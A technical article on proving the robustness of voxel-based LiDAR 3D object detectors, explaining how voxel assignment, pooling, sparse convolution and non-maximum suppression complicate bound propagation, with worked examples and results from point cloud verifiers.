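# Certifying voxel-based LiDAR object detectors: bound propagation through voxelization, sparse convolution and non-maximum suppression

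## How a LiDAR detector works and what a certificate must prove

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and measures how long each one takes to return. One sweep yields a point cloud, which is a list of positions in metres, each with the strength of its reflection. Self-driving vehicles use LiDAR object detectors to locate cars, pedestrians and cyclists in point clouds. A detector returns a list of 3D boxes, each with a class, a confidence score and a heading. Many detectors first sort the points into a grid, because convolutional networks work on regular arrays and a point cloud is an unordered list of varying length.

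A tiny change to a neural network's input sometimes changes its output sharply. Testing can find such cases but cannot rule them out. A robustness certificate is a proof that a stated output property holds for every input in a stated perturbation set. For a detector, the natural property is that it still finds the object. The standard proof methods suit networks that pass a fixed-size input through continuous layers. A grid-based LiDAR detector departs from this pattern in several places, and following one scan through a simple detector shows where.

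### One scan through PointPillars

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that uses only 2D convolutions. Its network for detecting cars in KITTI, a public benchmark of annotated driving scans, keeps the points up to 70.4 m ahead, up to 40 m to either side and between −3 and 1 m in height. Each point has x, y and z coordinates and a reflectance value.

The detector cuts the ground plane into squares 0.16 m wide, which makes 440 × 500 = 220,000 squares over that area. Each square and the space above it form a pillar, a special case of the voxel (a cell of a 3D grid). A scan from a 64-beam sensor puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 pillars, so about 97% are empty. Each point then receives five more numbers, for a total of nine: its offset in x, y and z from the mean of the points in its pillar, and its offset in x and y from the pillar's centre.

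To put this on a graphics processor, the detector packs the points into an array of shape 9 × 12,000 × 100, with room for 12,000 pillars of 100 points each. If a scan has too many pillars or a pillar has too many points, the detector keeps a random sample. It fills unused slots with zeros. The point encoder applies the same small network to each point: a linear layer, batch normalization (a rescaling with stored constants) and a ReLU, the function max(0, z). The output has shape 64 × 12,000 × 100. The detector then takes the maximum over the points of each pillar, which leaves a 64 × 12,000 array with one vector of 64 numbers per pillar. It copies each vector back to its pillar's place on the ground and writes zeros elsewhere, producing an image of the scene from above, the bird's-eye view (BEV), with shape 64 × 500 × 440.

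From here on the network resembles an ordinary image detector. Three blocks of 3 × 3 convolutions, with 4, 6 and 6 layers, work at strides of 2, 4 and 8 pillars and produce 64, 128 and 256 channels. The network upsamples the three outputs to the first block's resolution and concatenates them into an array of 384 × 250 × 220. The pillar grid's 500 rows do not divide evenly by 8, the stride of the last block. Yan, Mao and Li (2018) note in *SECOND* that their detector's cropped area needs slight adjustment so that later layers can downsample it. A certificate has to use the grid in the running code, which may differ from the published one.

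The detection head places two anchors at each of the 55,000 locations. An anchor is a preset box, here 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, facing 0 or 90 degrees. For each of the 110,000 anchors, the head outputs a class score, seven offsets (for position, size and angle) and a choice between two opposite headings. The detector turns the offsets into boxes with formulas such as x = xₐ + dₐ·Δx for position and w = wₐ·exp(Δw) for width, where the subscript a marks the anchor's values and dₐ is the diagonal of its base.

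Many anchors near one car produce nearly the same box, so the last step is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest. Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. PointPillars uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ignores the boxes' rotation in this step, which Lang and colleagues found much faster than the exact computation and similar in accuracy. The whole detection pass took 16.2 ms on a desktop graphics card.

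The first abrupt change in this chain occurs when points are assigned to pillars. A point at x = 0.159 m lies in the first pillar, whose centre is at 0.08 m, so its offset from the centre is +0.079 m. Moving it 2 mm to 0.161 m puts it in the second pillar, with an offset of −0.079 m. The means of both pillars also change abruptly. If the point was alone in the first pillar, that pillar's 64 numbers in the BEV image drop to zero and 64 others appear in the neighbouring cell. When a pillar is overfull, random sampling makes the detector's output depend on the random draw as well as the scan, so a proof must fix the draw or cover every possible one.

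### What VoxelNet, SECOND and CenterPoint do differently

PointPillars simplified *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017), which also splits the height, using voxels of 0.2 × 0.2 m on the ground and 0.4 m in height. For cars that gives a grid of 352 × 400 × 10, or 1.4 million cells, of which more than 90% are typically empty. Up to 35 randomly chosen points per voxel pass through two encoding layers. Each layer computes features for every point, takes their maximum, and attaches that maximum to each point's features, so the second layer works on information about the whole voxel. The output, 128 numbers per voxel, goes into a dense array of 128 × 10 × 400 × 352. Three layers of 3D convolution shrink the height from 10 to 2, and the network folds the remaining two levels into the channels to get a BEV image of 128 × 400 × 352. The 3D layers take 170 of the detector's 225 ms.

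SECOND keeps VoxelNet's voxel size and encoder but reduces the computation. A KITTI scan occupies only 5,000 to 8,000 voxels, so Yan and colleagues store and compute only those locations, called active sites, and treat everything else as exactly zero. An ordinary sparse convolution produces an output wherever its filter touches at least one active site. SECOND also uses submanifold convolutions, which produce an output only where the input at that same location was active, so the active region doesn't grow layer by layer. With 64 channels, a sparse layer ran about 66 times as fast as its dense counterpart. Sparsity complicates certification because the set of computed locations now depends on the scan. SECOND also trains its angle output on the sine of the error, which treats a box and its reverse as equal, and uses a separate classifier to pick the direction.

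*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) kept the earlier encoders and replaced the anchors. Its detector, CenterPoint, outputs one heatmap per class over the BEV grid and takes each local peak, a cell whose value exceeds those of its eight neighbours, as the centre of an object. For each peak, it also predicts a fine position correction, the height above ground, the logarithm of the size, and the sine and cosine of the heading. An optional second stage samples the BEV features at the predicted centre and at the centres of the four sides, then refines the box and replaces its score with the square root of the product of two scores. CenterPoint still uses NMS, and the second stage runs on the top 500 boxes that survive it.

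Cell sizes vary widely, as the table below shows for KITTI and two larger driving datasets, the Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes. *AEPF*, a later detector that combines camera and LiDAR features, runs SECOND's backbone on voxels a quarter as wide as the original ones. On a finer grid, a movement of a given size can push more points across a cell wall.

| Detector | Dataset | Cell size in m (x × y × z) | Grid |
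|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | KITTI, cars | 0.16 × 0.16 × full height | 440 × 500 |
| VoxelNet, SECOND | KITTI, cars | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 352 × 400 × 10 |
| CenterPoint, pillars | Waymo | 0.32 × 0.32 × full height | 470 × 470 |
| CenterPoint, voxels | Waymo | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 | 1504 × 1504 × 40 |
| CenterPoint, pillars | nuScenes | 0.2 × 0.2 × full height | 512 × 512 |
| CenterPoint, voxels | nuScenes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 1024 × 1024 × 40 |
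| AEPF | KITTI-sized grid | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 1408 × 1600 × 40 |

Implementations also differ in how they fill the cells. *Rethinking Voxelization and Classification for 3D Object Detection* (Murhij, Golodkov and Yudin, 2023) uses a "dynamic" voxelizer with no cap on points per cell and no padding. This removes the random draw, which makes a proof easier, but array sizes then vary from scan to scan. *Real-Time And Robust 3D Object Detection with Roadside LiDARs* (Zimmer, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the cap and chooses points by farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. Moving one point slightly can change the whole selection. Two detectors both called PointPillars may therefore need different proofs.

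### Intervals and lines

Most certificates for neural networks rely on sound bounds, which are intervals or lines that enclose every value a computation can take under the allowed perturbations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the method that takes the least computation. It replaces each value in the network with a lower and an upper bound and propagates both layer by layer. For an affine layer z = Wx + b whose inputs have midpoints m and half-widths h, the outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the lower and upper input bounds gives the output bounds.

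Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

z₁ = x + y, z₂ = x − y, f = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

The true maximum of f is 2. When both neurons are positive, f equals 2x, and when only one is, f equals that neuron's value, which never exceeds 2. IBP gives [−2, 2] for both z₁ and z₂, then [0, 2] after each ReLU, and so [0, 4] for f. This bound is sound but twice the true maximum. For f to reach 4, z₁ would need y = 1 and z₂ would need y = −1, which is impossible because both neurons share the same y, but IBP bounds each neuron separately and loses that dependence.

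Linear relaxation keeps that record by enclosing each nonlinear function between two straight lines in its input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, set out the usual lines for a ReLU whose input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

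f ≤ (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1 = x + 2 ≤ 3.

The y terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. Setting α = 0 gives the lower bound 0, which is exact. CROWN does this for deep networks by substituting the lines backwards from the output to the input.

If a bound is still too loose, the verifier can cut the input region into pieces and bound each one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. In the example, cutting the range of x at 0 gives upper bounds of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right, so the overall bound drops to 8/3. Further cuts can bring it as close to 2 as desired.

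That convergence depends on continuity. Let s(t) be 0 for t < 0 and 1 for t ≥ 0, and let t range over [−δ, δ]. IBP returns [0, 1] however small δ is. Linear bounds have the same problem. A lower line must stay at or below 0 for all negative t, and hence at t = 0, while an upper line must reach at least 1 there, so a gap of 1 remains at the jump. Both methods' bounds are still sound, but they are useless at the jump because shrinking the perturbation does not tighten them. Splitting the region exactly at the jump closes the gap, but if m points can each cross one cell wall, this creates up to 2ᵐ cases.

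Both methods also need an input of fixed size. Li and colleagues define the functions their tool accepts as computation graphs, in which every node holds a vector of fixed length and takes input from a fixed list of nodes. The input region is a box with the same number of dimensions as the input. In a voxel detector, the points' positions determine which points feed which cell, so the graph's connections change within the perturbation set.

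### The perturbation sets

A scan is a set X = {p₁, …, pₙ}, where each point p has coordinates x, y, z and a reflectance r. A certificate can cover any of the following sets of altered scans.

- Displacement: each coordinate of each point changes by at most ε metres, independently of the others, and reflectance stays as it was. The number ε is the point displacement radius.
- Displacement along the ray: each point p moves to p + t·d with |t| ≤ ε, where d is the unit vector from the sensor to the point.
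- Addition: up to k new points appear anywhere in the detection range.
- Deletion: up to k points vanish.
- Rigid motion of one object: every point p of the object moves to R(φ)(p − c) + c + v. Here c is the centre of the object's box, R(φ) is a rotation about the vertical axis by an angle of at most φₘₐₓ, and v is a shift of at most a stated length.

The ray set matches how LiDAR errors arise, since the direction of a beam is usually better known than the distance along it. No component of a unit vector exceeds 1, so the ray set lies inside the displacement set of the same radius, and a certificate for displacement also covers range errors, but not the reverse. The match is imperfect because real sensor noise has no hard limit. In a simulated sensor with 131,072 points per frame, Zimmer and colleagues disturbed each point along its ray with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that noise is normal,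 a radius of three standard deviations still leaves about 350 points per frame outside the set. In merged scans, the rays also start from different places. On nuScenes, Yin and colleagues follow the common practice of adding points from earlier frames to the current one, and the rays of those points start where the sensor stood at the earlier moment.

Adding or deleting points changes the length of the input. A scan of n points is a vector of 4n numbers, and a scan with one more point has 4n + 4, so no box around the first vector contains the second. Padding to a fixed array, as PointPillars does, keeps the length constant, but an added point can still change the values greatly. If a new point lands 40 m ahead, it replaces a zero with 40 in one slot, and an interval that covers both cases has to run from 0 to 40. The new point also shifts the mean of its pillar, may occupy a pillar that was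 empty, and triggers random sampling if its pillar is already full. There are about 10⁴³ ways to delete 10 points from a scan of 100,000, so checking each case separately is infeasible. Even displacement alone can change the number of points, by moving a point near the edge of the detection range out of it.

A rigid motion has few parameters but can move points far. Zhou and Tuzel generate extra training data by rotating each object and its points by up to 18 degrees and shifting them at random. At 18 degrees, a point at the corner of a 3.9 × 1.6 m car moves about 0.66 m, roughly four pillars. A displacement set that contained this motion would need a radius so large that it would also let the car's points scatter into a shapeless cloud. The true box moves with the object, so the output property has to refer to the moved box. The set of rigid motions is still an idealization, because a car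 that really turned would also show the sensor different surfaces and hide different parts of the scene.

### The output property

Let D(X) be the list of boxes that the detector returns after NMS, and let b* be the true box of an object of class c. The property to certify is:

for every X′ in the perturbation set, D(X′) contains a box b of class c with score(b) > s and IoU(b, b*) ≥ τ.

The score threshold s is the one the vehicle's software uses to discard weak detections. The IoU threshold τ can be taken from the benchmarks. KITTI uses 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, and Waymo uses 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. If a predicted box matches a 3.9 × 1.6 m car exactly, shifting it 0.28 m sideways or 0.69 m lengthwise lowers the IoU to 0.7. KITTI applies the same threshold to IoU on the ground and in 3D. For upright boxes, 3D IoU never exceeds IoU on the ground,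 so a certificate for 3D IoU also covers IoU on the ground. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, so a certificate for that benchmark would bound this distance instead of the IoU.

Because "for every" comes before "contains a box", different altered scans may satisfy the property through different boxes, for instance when two neighbouring anchors swap places as the best match. A simpler proof picks one anchor and shows that its box keeps a high enough score and overlap and survives NMS on every altered scan. This proof is sound, but it fails if no single anchor works for every altered scan, even when the detector always finds the car. The proof must cover NMS separately from score and overlap, because NMS can delete a good box in favour of one with a higher score but a worse position.

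Under this definition, an object that the detector misses in the unaltered scan cannot be certified, because every perturbation set includes that scan. The definition also does not restrict false positives, so a detector that reported a car everywhere could satisfy it. Certified results therefore mean little without ordinary accuracy figures.

The table below classifies each stage twice, first for altered scans in which every point stays in its cell, then for scans in which points may change cells, appear or disappear. Batch normalization counts as affine because a deployed network uses stored constants for it.

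| Stage | Operation | All points stay in their cells | Points may change cell, appear or vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range crop and cell assignment | Drop distant points, round coordinates down to a cell index | Affine (constant index) | Discontinuous |
| Sampling of overfull cells | Random subset | Affine for one fixed draw | Discontinuous |
| Offsets from cell mean and centre | Averages and differences | Affine | Discontinuous |
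| Point encoder, linear part | Linear layer, batch normalization | Affine | Affine for each point |
| Point encoder, ReLU | max(0, z) | Piecewise linear | Piecewise linear |
| Pooling within a cell | Maximum over points | Piecewise linear | Discontinuous |
| Copying to the BEV image | Write features at cell index | Affine | Discontinuous |
| Sparse 3D convolution (SECOND) | Weighted sums over active sites | Affine | Discontinuous |
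| 2D convolutions, batch normalization | Weighted sums | Affine | Affine |
| ReLU in the backbone | max(0, z) | Piecewise linear | Piecewise linear |
| Class scores | Sigmoid or softmax | Smooth nonlinear | Smooth nonlinear |
| Box position from anchor offsets | Scale and shift | Affine | Affine |
| Box size | Exponential | Smooth nonlinear | Smooth nonlinear |
| Choice of heading (PointPillars, SECOND) | Pick the larger of two scores | Discontinuous | Discontinuous |
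| Heatmap peaks (CenterPoint) | Compare with eight neighbours | Discontinuous | Discontinuous |
| Score threshold and NMS | Sort, compare, delete | Discontinuous | Discontinuous |

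## Bounding the voxel assignment and the features of each voxel

A grid-based detector sorts points into cells by rounding down. If the grid starts at x₀ and its cells are v wide, a point at x belongs to column i = ⌊(x − x₀)/v⌋, and the other axes work the same way. The detector uses i as an address that decides where the point's features go and never multiplies it by a weight, so the simple linear relaxation of the floor function, t − 1 ≤ ⌊t⌋ ≤ t, doesn't help. A verifier instead has to bound a variable b that is 1 if the point lies in a given cell and 0 otherwise. Because b is a step function of x, its interval is [0, 1] whenever the point can cross a wall of that cell.

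### How many points can change cell

A point can change cell if it lies within ε of a wall on at least one axis. As long as ε is below half the cell size, these positions take up a share 2ε/v of the cell on each axis. For points placed uniformly in their cells, the share that can change cell is

1 − ∏ₐ (1 − 2ε/vₐ),

where the product runs over the grid's axes (two for pillars, three for voxels) and vₐ is the cell size on axis a.

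In the 0.16 m pillars of Lang and colleagues, a radius of 2 cm gives 2ε/v = 0.25 on each axis, so 1 − 0.75² = 43.75% of the points can change pillar. For their submission to the nuScenes test set, Yin and colleagues refined CenterPoint's ground grid from 0.1 m to 0.075 m, but they don't state the height of the finer cells. If the height stayed at 0.2 m, 83% of the points could change voxel at 2 cm. The last column of the table gives the average number of cells that one point can reach, ∏ₐ (1 + 2ε/vₐ).

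| Cell size in m | Share at ε = 0.5 cm | ε = 1 cm | ε = 2 cm | Cells per point at 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar, 0.32 × 0.32 (CenterPoint, Waymo) | 6% | 12% | 23% | 1.27 |
| Pillar, 0.2 × 0.2 (CenterPoint, nuScenes) | 10% | 19% | 36% | 1.44 |
| Pillar, 0.16 × 0.16 (PointPillars) | 12% | 23% | 44% | 1.56 |
| Voxel, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 (VoxelNet, SECOND) | 12% | 23% | 42% | 1.58 |
| Voxel, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 (CenterPoint, nuScenes) | 23% | 42% | 71% | 2.35 |
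| Voxel, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 (CenterPoint, Waymo) | 24% | 45% | 74% | 2.48 |
| Voxel, 0.075 × 0.075 × 0.2 (finer nuScenes grid) | 29% | 52% | 83% | 2.82 |
| Voxel, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 (AEPF) | 42% | 71% | 98% | 4.54 |

Real points are not uniformly distributed. A flat road puts thousands of points at nearly the same height. Almost all of them can change voxel if that height is at a voxel wall, but almost none can change layer if it is in the middle of one. The side of a car parked parallel to the grid has the same effect on a horizontal axis. The formula is useful for choosing a grid or a radius, but a verifier should count the actual points.

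If points move only along the ray, the share falls to 1 − ∏ₐ (1 − 2ε|dₐ|/vₐ), where dₐ is the component of the ray's direction on axis a. For nearly horizontal rays in PointPillars with ε = 2 cm, it lies between 25% (a ray parallel to an axis) and 32% (a diagonal ray).

A move of less than half a cell crosses at most one wall per axis, so each point can reach up to 4 pillars or 8 voxels. If it moves only along its ray, it can reach at most 3 pillars or 4 voxels. These counts multiply across points. Each axis on which a point lies within ε of a wall doubles the number of joint assignments, and the average number of doublings per point is the sum of 2ε/vₐ over the axes. At ε = 2 cm, this is 0.5 for PointPillars and 1 for CenterPoint's main nuScenes voxels. A car with 100 points then has about 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵ possible assignments in the pillar grid and 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ in the voxel grid. The points move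 independently, so all of these assignments can occur, and there are too many for a verifier to check one by one.

### Four ways to treat the assignment

The simplest option is to let each point move by up to ε but only within its own cell. The pipeline up to the BEV image then stays piecewise linear, and existing tools apply. The result is sound for this smaller perturbation set but proves nothing about scans in which a point crosses a cell wall. At ε = 2 cm in PointPillars, the restriction affects 44% of the points. Someone can also introduce it by accident by running the voxelization once, exporting the rest of the network and perturbing the coordinates at the exported network's input. A person judging a certificate should therefore check whether the code reassigns points to cells after moving them.

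Without that restriction, the assignment is guaranteed to stay fixed only while every point moves less than the smallest distance between any point and a voxel wall. For 100 uniformly placed points in 0.16 m pillars, this distance has a median of 0.28 mm. For a nuScenes scan of 30,000 points in 0.2 m pillars, it is about 0.001 mm.

A second option is to give each cell one of three states. A point is confined if it can reach only one cell. A cell is certainly occupied if it holds a confined point, possibly occupied if only unconfined points can reach it, and never occupied if no point can. One pass over the points finds the cells each can reach, and the method takes time linear in the number of points. For independent displacements the states are exact, because if every point in a cell can leave it, all of them can leave at once. For a rigid motion the states are sound but can be loose, since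 a car's points move together and one may enter a cell whenever another leaves. If up to k points can be deleted, a cell needs more than k confined points to be certainly occupied. If even one point can be added, every empty cell in the detection range becomes possibly occupied.

Occupancy is easy to bound for dense cells, and most of the difficulty comes from isolated points. In PointPillars with a 2 cm perturbation, a pillar with one point has a 44% chance of being only possibly occupied, but with five points the chance falls to 1.6%. Five points in a pillar also have a 49% chance of making an empty neighbour on a given side possibly occupied. Objects are therefore surrounded by cells whose occupancy is uncertain, which affects the set of active sites in later sparse convolutions.

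The third option, branching, cuts the perturbation set at the voxel walls and bounds each piece separately. Each piece has a fixed assignment, and together the pieces cover the whole set. If a tool can handle about 32,000 pieces at once, the order of magnitude that Li and colleagues report for alpha-beta-CROWN, it can handle 15 doublings of the number of pieces. That corresponds to 30 points at 2 cm in PointPillars, or 600 points at 1 mm. A verifier can also branch only on the points that widen the final bound most and treat the others with occupancy states.

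The fourth option is to encode the assignment with integer variables. Suppose the range [l, u] of a coordinate x contains one wall at w. With a binary variable b that is 0 on the left of the wall and 1 on the right, the constraint is

l + (w − l)·b ≤ x ≤ w + (u − w)·b.

Setting b = 0 gives l ≤ x ≤ w, and b = 1 gives w ≤ x ≤ u. A mixed-integer solver searches over the assignments and discards whole groups at a time, but its run time still grows exponentially in the worst case. For a car with 100 points at 2 cm, the assignment needs about 50 binary variables. The encoder adds far more, because the 100 points form about 156 point–pillar pairs, each pair passes through 64 ReLUs, and every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative needs a binary variable. Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, regard exact verification as out of reach even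 for point cloud classifiers.

The integer encoding remains useful if b may take any value between 0 and 1. A point can then lie partly in two cells, which never happens in the detector, so the bounds are looser but still sound. The verifier builds a graph containing every point–cell pair that can occur and treats each b as an extra input. This graph has the fixed shape that CROWN-type tools need, and for PointPillars at 2 cm it holds only about 1.56 times as many pairs as the original scan. Because the two cells share the same b, the bounds can't count the point fully in both.

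| Treatment | Displaced scans it covers | Added cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid crossing | Only those in which no point changes cell | None | Leaves out 44% of points' full range (PointPillars, 2 cm) |
| Occupancy states | All | One pass over the points | Treats neighbouring cells as independent |
| Branching at walls | All | Doubles with every wall | Feasible for tens of points at 2 cm |
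| Integer variables | All | Exponential in the worst case | Encoder ReLUs add thousands of variables |
| Integer variables relaxed to [0, 1] | All | One extra input per point and wall | Allows points split between cells |

### A pillar with three points

Whichever treatment a verifier uses, it also has to bound the features that the encoder computes from an uncertain set of points. Take the PointPillars pillar that runs from x = 0 to 0.16 m, with three points A, B and C at x = 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 m. All three lie in the middle of the pillar in y, and ε is 2 cm. A and B are confined, but C can reach x = 0.17 m and so enter the next pillar, which is empty. Replace the 64-feature encoder with a single feature,

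f = ReLU(10·d + 0.3),

where d is a point's offset in x from the mean of its pillar. The pillar's feature is the maximum of f over its points.

In the original scan the mean is 0.09 m. The offsets are −0.05, −0.01 and 0.06 m, so f is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.9 for C, and the pillar's feature is 0.9. If C moves right to just short of the wall, the feature rises to 0.97. Once C crosses, the mean of A and B is 0.06 m and the first pillar's feature drops to 0.5. C is now alone in the next pillar and lies on its own mean, so d = 0 and that pillar's feature jumps from 0 to 0.3.

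The mean is the first quantity to bound. Dividing an interval for the sum by an interval for the count is sound but very loose. Here the sum lies in [0.08, 0.32] and the count is 2 or 3, so the mean lies in [0.027, 0.16]. If the same pillar were 40 m ahead, the sum would lie between about 80 and 120 m, and the interval for the mean would run from 27 to 60 m. Measuring coordinates from the pillar's edge stops the interval from widening with distance. The mean of points in a pillar also always lies inside the pillar, which bounds it directly.

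The mean has exact bounds even when the set of points in the cell is uncertain. The largest possible mean comes from placing every point at its upper limit within the cell, averaging the confined points, and then adding uncertain points from highest to lowest as long as each exceeds the current average. The smallest comes from placing every point at its lower limit and adding uncertain points from lowest to highest as long as each is below the current average. In the example, the confined points average at most 0.08 m, and adding C at 0.16 m raises this to 0.107 m. The smallest mean is 0.04 m, without C. This procedure only requires sorting the points, although the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of uncertain points.

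A point's offset from the mean is harder to bound tightly because the mean includes the point itself. For a fixed set of m points, the offset is a linear function of their coordinates and varies by ±2ε(m − 1)/m. Subtracting an interval for the mean from an interval for the point gives the looser bound ±2ε. The gap is largest for a lone point, whose offset is always 0. Linear bounds avoid this looseness for a fixed set. If the set is uncertain, a verifier can compute linear bounds for each possible set, or for each possible count if there are many sets.

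Max pooling can be bounded without searching through every subset of points that might be in the pillar. The pooled feature is at least the largest lower bound among the confined points and at most the largest upper bound among all points that can be present. If no point is confined, the lower bound is 0, because an empty pillar contains zeros and a ReLU never outputs less. Similarly, any linear lower bound on the maximum over the confined points is a valid lower bound on the pooled feature, and any linear upper bound on the maximum over all points that can be present is a valid upper bound.

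The table compares these treatments on the example.

| Treatment | Feature of the pillar | Feature of the next pillar |
|---|---|---|
| C may not cross the wall | [0.63, 1.10] | 0 |
| Two cases, split at the wall: C stays | [0.63, 1.10] | 0 |
| Two cases, split at the wall: C leaves | [0.30, 0.70] | 0.30 |
| Exact offset range for each point over both cases, then pooling | [0, 1.10] | [0, 0.30] |
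| Exact range for the mean, subtracted from each point's interval | [0, 1.50] | [0, 0.40] |
| Separate intervals for sum and count | [0, 1.63] | Undefined, the count can be 0 |

The true range over both cases is [0.30, 1.10]. Pooling the exact offset ranges gives a lower bound of 0 because it ignores that B's feature reaches its lowest value only when C is present, and C's feature is then larger. Forbidding the crossing gives a range about 40% narrower than the true one.

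The relaxed variable b recovers some of the precision that the intervals lose. Let b be 0 if C stays and 1 if it leaves. The pillar's feature then lies between 0.63 − 0.33b and 1.10 − 0.40b, and the next pillar's feature equals 0.30b. If a later convolution adds the two features, their sum is at most 1.10 − 0.10b, and so at most 1.10, the true maximum. Separate intervals give an upper bound of 1.40 because they allow C to be in both pillars at once.

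If ε were 1.1 cm instead of 2 cm, C could still barely cross into the next pillar, and that pillar's feature would still cover [0, 0.30]. The width of that range depends on how strongly the encoder responds to a single point, so a network that responds less strongly to lone points would be easier to certify.

### Capped cells and random draws

Random sampling matters only when a scan exceeds the cap on points per cell or on the number of cells, so the easiest remedy is to prove that no allowed scan does. In PointPillars, sampling never occurs in a pillar if at most 100 points, confined and uncertain combined, can reach it. For the pillar cap, the total of certainly and possibly occupied pillars must be at most 12,000. A busy KITTI scan occupies about 9,000, which leaves room for about 3,000 that are only possibly occupied. The pillar test can fail even when no allowed scan would reach the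 cap, because not all the uncertain pillars can be occupied at the same time.

When a pillar can overflow, the proof has to cover every possible draw. Suppose a pillar holds 100 points and 110 are confined to it. The worst draw discards the ten points with the largest features, so the lower bound falls to the 11th largest of the points' lower bounds, while the upper bound doesn't change. If some points are uncertain, the lower bound is the smaller of the largest lower bound among the confined points and the 100th smallest lower bound among all the points that can be present. Both rules also cover farthest-point sampling and any other selection method, since they allow every subset.

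Fixing the random seed helps only if the points can't change cell. The seed determines which positions in a list the sampler picks, and a point that enters or leaves a pillar changes the length of the list, so the same seed can then select a quite different subset. The order of sampling and averaging also matters. Lang and colleagues describe the offsets from the mean before the sampling, so the mean covers every point in the pillar. An implementation that samples first would take the mean of the sample, and its bounds must then allow for a different mean in every draw. Dynamic voxelization, which Murhij and colleagues use, has no cap and so avoids these problems.

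### What verifiers for point cloud classifiers achieved

The robustness of complete LiDAR detectors is still mostly evaluated by testing. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attack LiDAR-only detectors and say that very few such studies exist. Verifiers that compute sound bounds for point clouds have addressed a simpler network, PointNet. It applies the same small network to every point, takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, and classifies the object from the pooled vector. The encoder in a pillar is a one-layer PointNet, so these verifiers show how well the bounds inside a cell can work.

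One of the two parts of 3DCertify, by Lorenz and colleagues, bounds a geometric change, such as a rotation or a twist, with a linear function of the angle plus an error interval. This would suit rigid motions of a car. When a 3.9 × 1.6 m car rotates by up to 5 degrees, its corner moves up to about 18 cm, but the error term is only about 8 mm. The positions therefore have tight linear bounds, even though the full rotation takes the corner across at least one wall of a 0.16 m grid.

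The other part improves the bounds for pooling. The DeepPoly verifier, on which 3DCertify builds, bounds the maximum from above by a constant, the largest upper bound among the inputs. 3DCertify instead uses an upper bound that varies linearly with the inputs. For x₁ in [−1, 0.25] and x₂ in [0, 1], DeepPoly gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 1 and 3DCertify gives max(x₁, x₂) ≤ 0.25 + 0.75·x₂. It derives these bounds from the convex hull of all the cases, the smallest convex region that contains them. The computation needed for the hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools in groups of up to ten and then pools the results.

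They tested it on 100 objects from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models in 40 classes, and report the share of correctly classified objects they could certify. For rotations of up to 3 degrees about the vertical axis, this share fell from 97.5% with 16 points per object to 37.1% with 1,024. With DeepPoly's own pooling bound, it was 28.1% at 1,024 points. Larger pools give looser bounds, and a pillar in PointPillars pools at most 100 points, which favours a grid detector.

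Certification was much harder when every point could move by up to 0.01 per coordinate, with the object scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1. The results depended more on how the network was trained than on the verifier. With 64 points, 3DCertify certified none of the objects after ordinary training and 22.2% after adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs. Training on IBP bounds raised the share to 91.4%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.6%. An IBP-trained network with 2,048 points reached 94.9% certified at 77.4% accuracy.

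Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) built 3DVerifier to handle larger networks and the complete PointNet, which also contains an alignment network. That part predicts a matrix from the point cloud and multiplies the points by it, so the verifier has to bound a product of two uncertain numbers. For p in [l₁, u₁] and q in [l₂, u₂], they use

l₂p + l₁q − l₁l₂ ≤ pq ≤ u₂p + l₁q − l₁u₂.

The same lines can be used in a voxel encoder, which also multiplies two uncertain numbers when it multiplies a feature by the variable b or a sum by the reciprocal of the count.

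The table gives average certified radii for PointNet with max pooling and without the alignment network, under a limit on how far each coordinate can move. A binary search of up to ten steps looks for the largest radius that can be certified, and the times are for one step on a server processor. The last column shows the smaller of the average distances at which two standard attacks succeeded. No sound verifier could certify a larger average radius.

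| Points | Layers | 3DCertify radius | Time | 3DVerifier radius | Time | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 | 0.0079 | 0.54 s | 0.0137 | 0.40 s | 0.0222 |
| 64 | 9 | 0.0036 | 51 s | 0.0051 | 8.3 s | 0.0201 |
| 512 | 5 | 0.0070 | 19 s | 0.0108 | 7.7 s | 0.0243 |
| 512 | 9 (10 objects) | 0.0030 | 487 s | 0.0052 | 58 s | 0.0174 |
| 1,024 | 5 | 0.0085 | 21 s | 0.0135 | 14 s | 0.0345 |

In these runs, 3DVerifier certified radii between a quarter and three fifths of the attack distance. A full search for one 512-point object on a nine-layer network would take about ten minutes.

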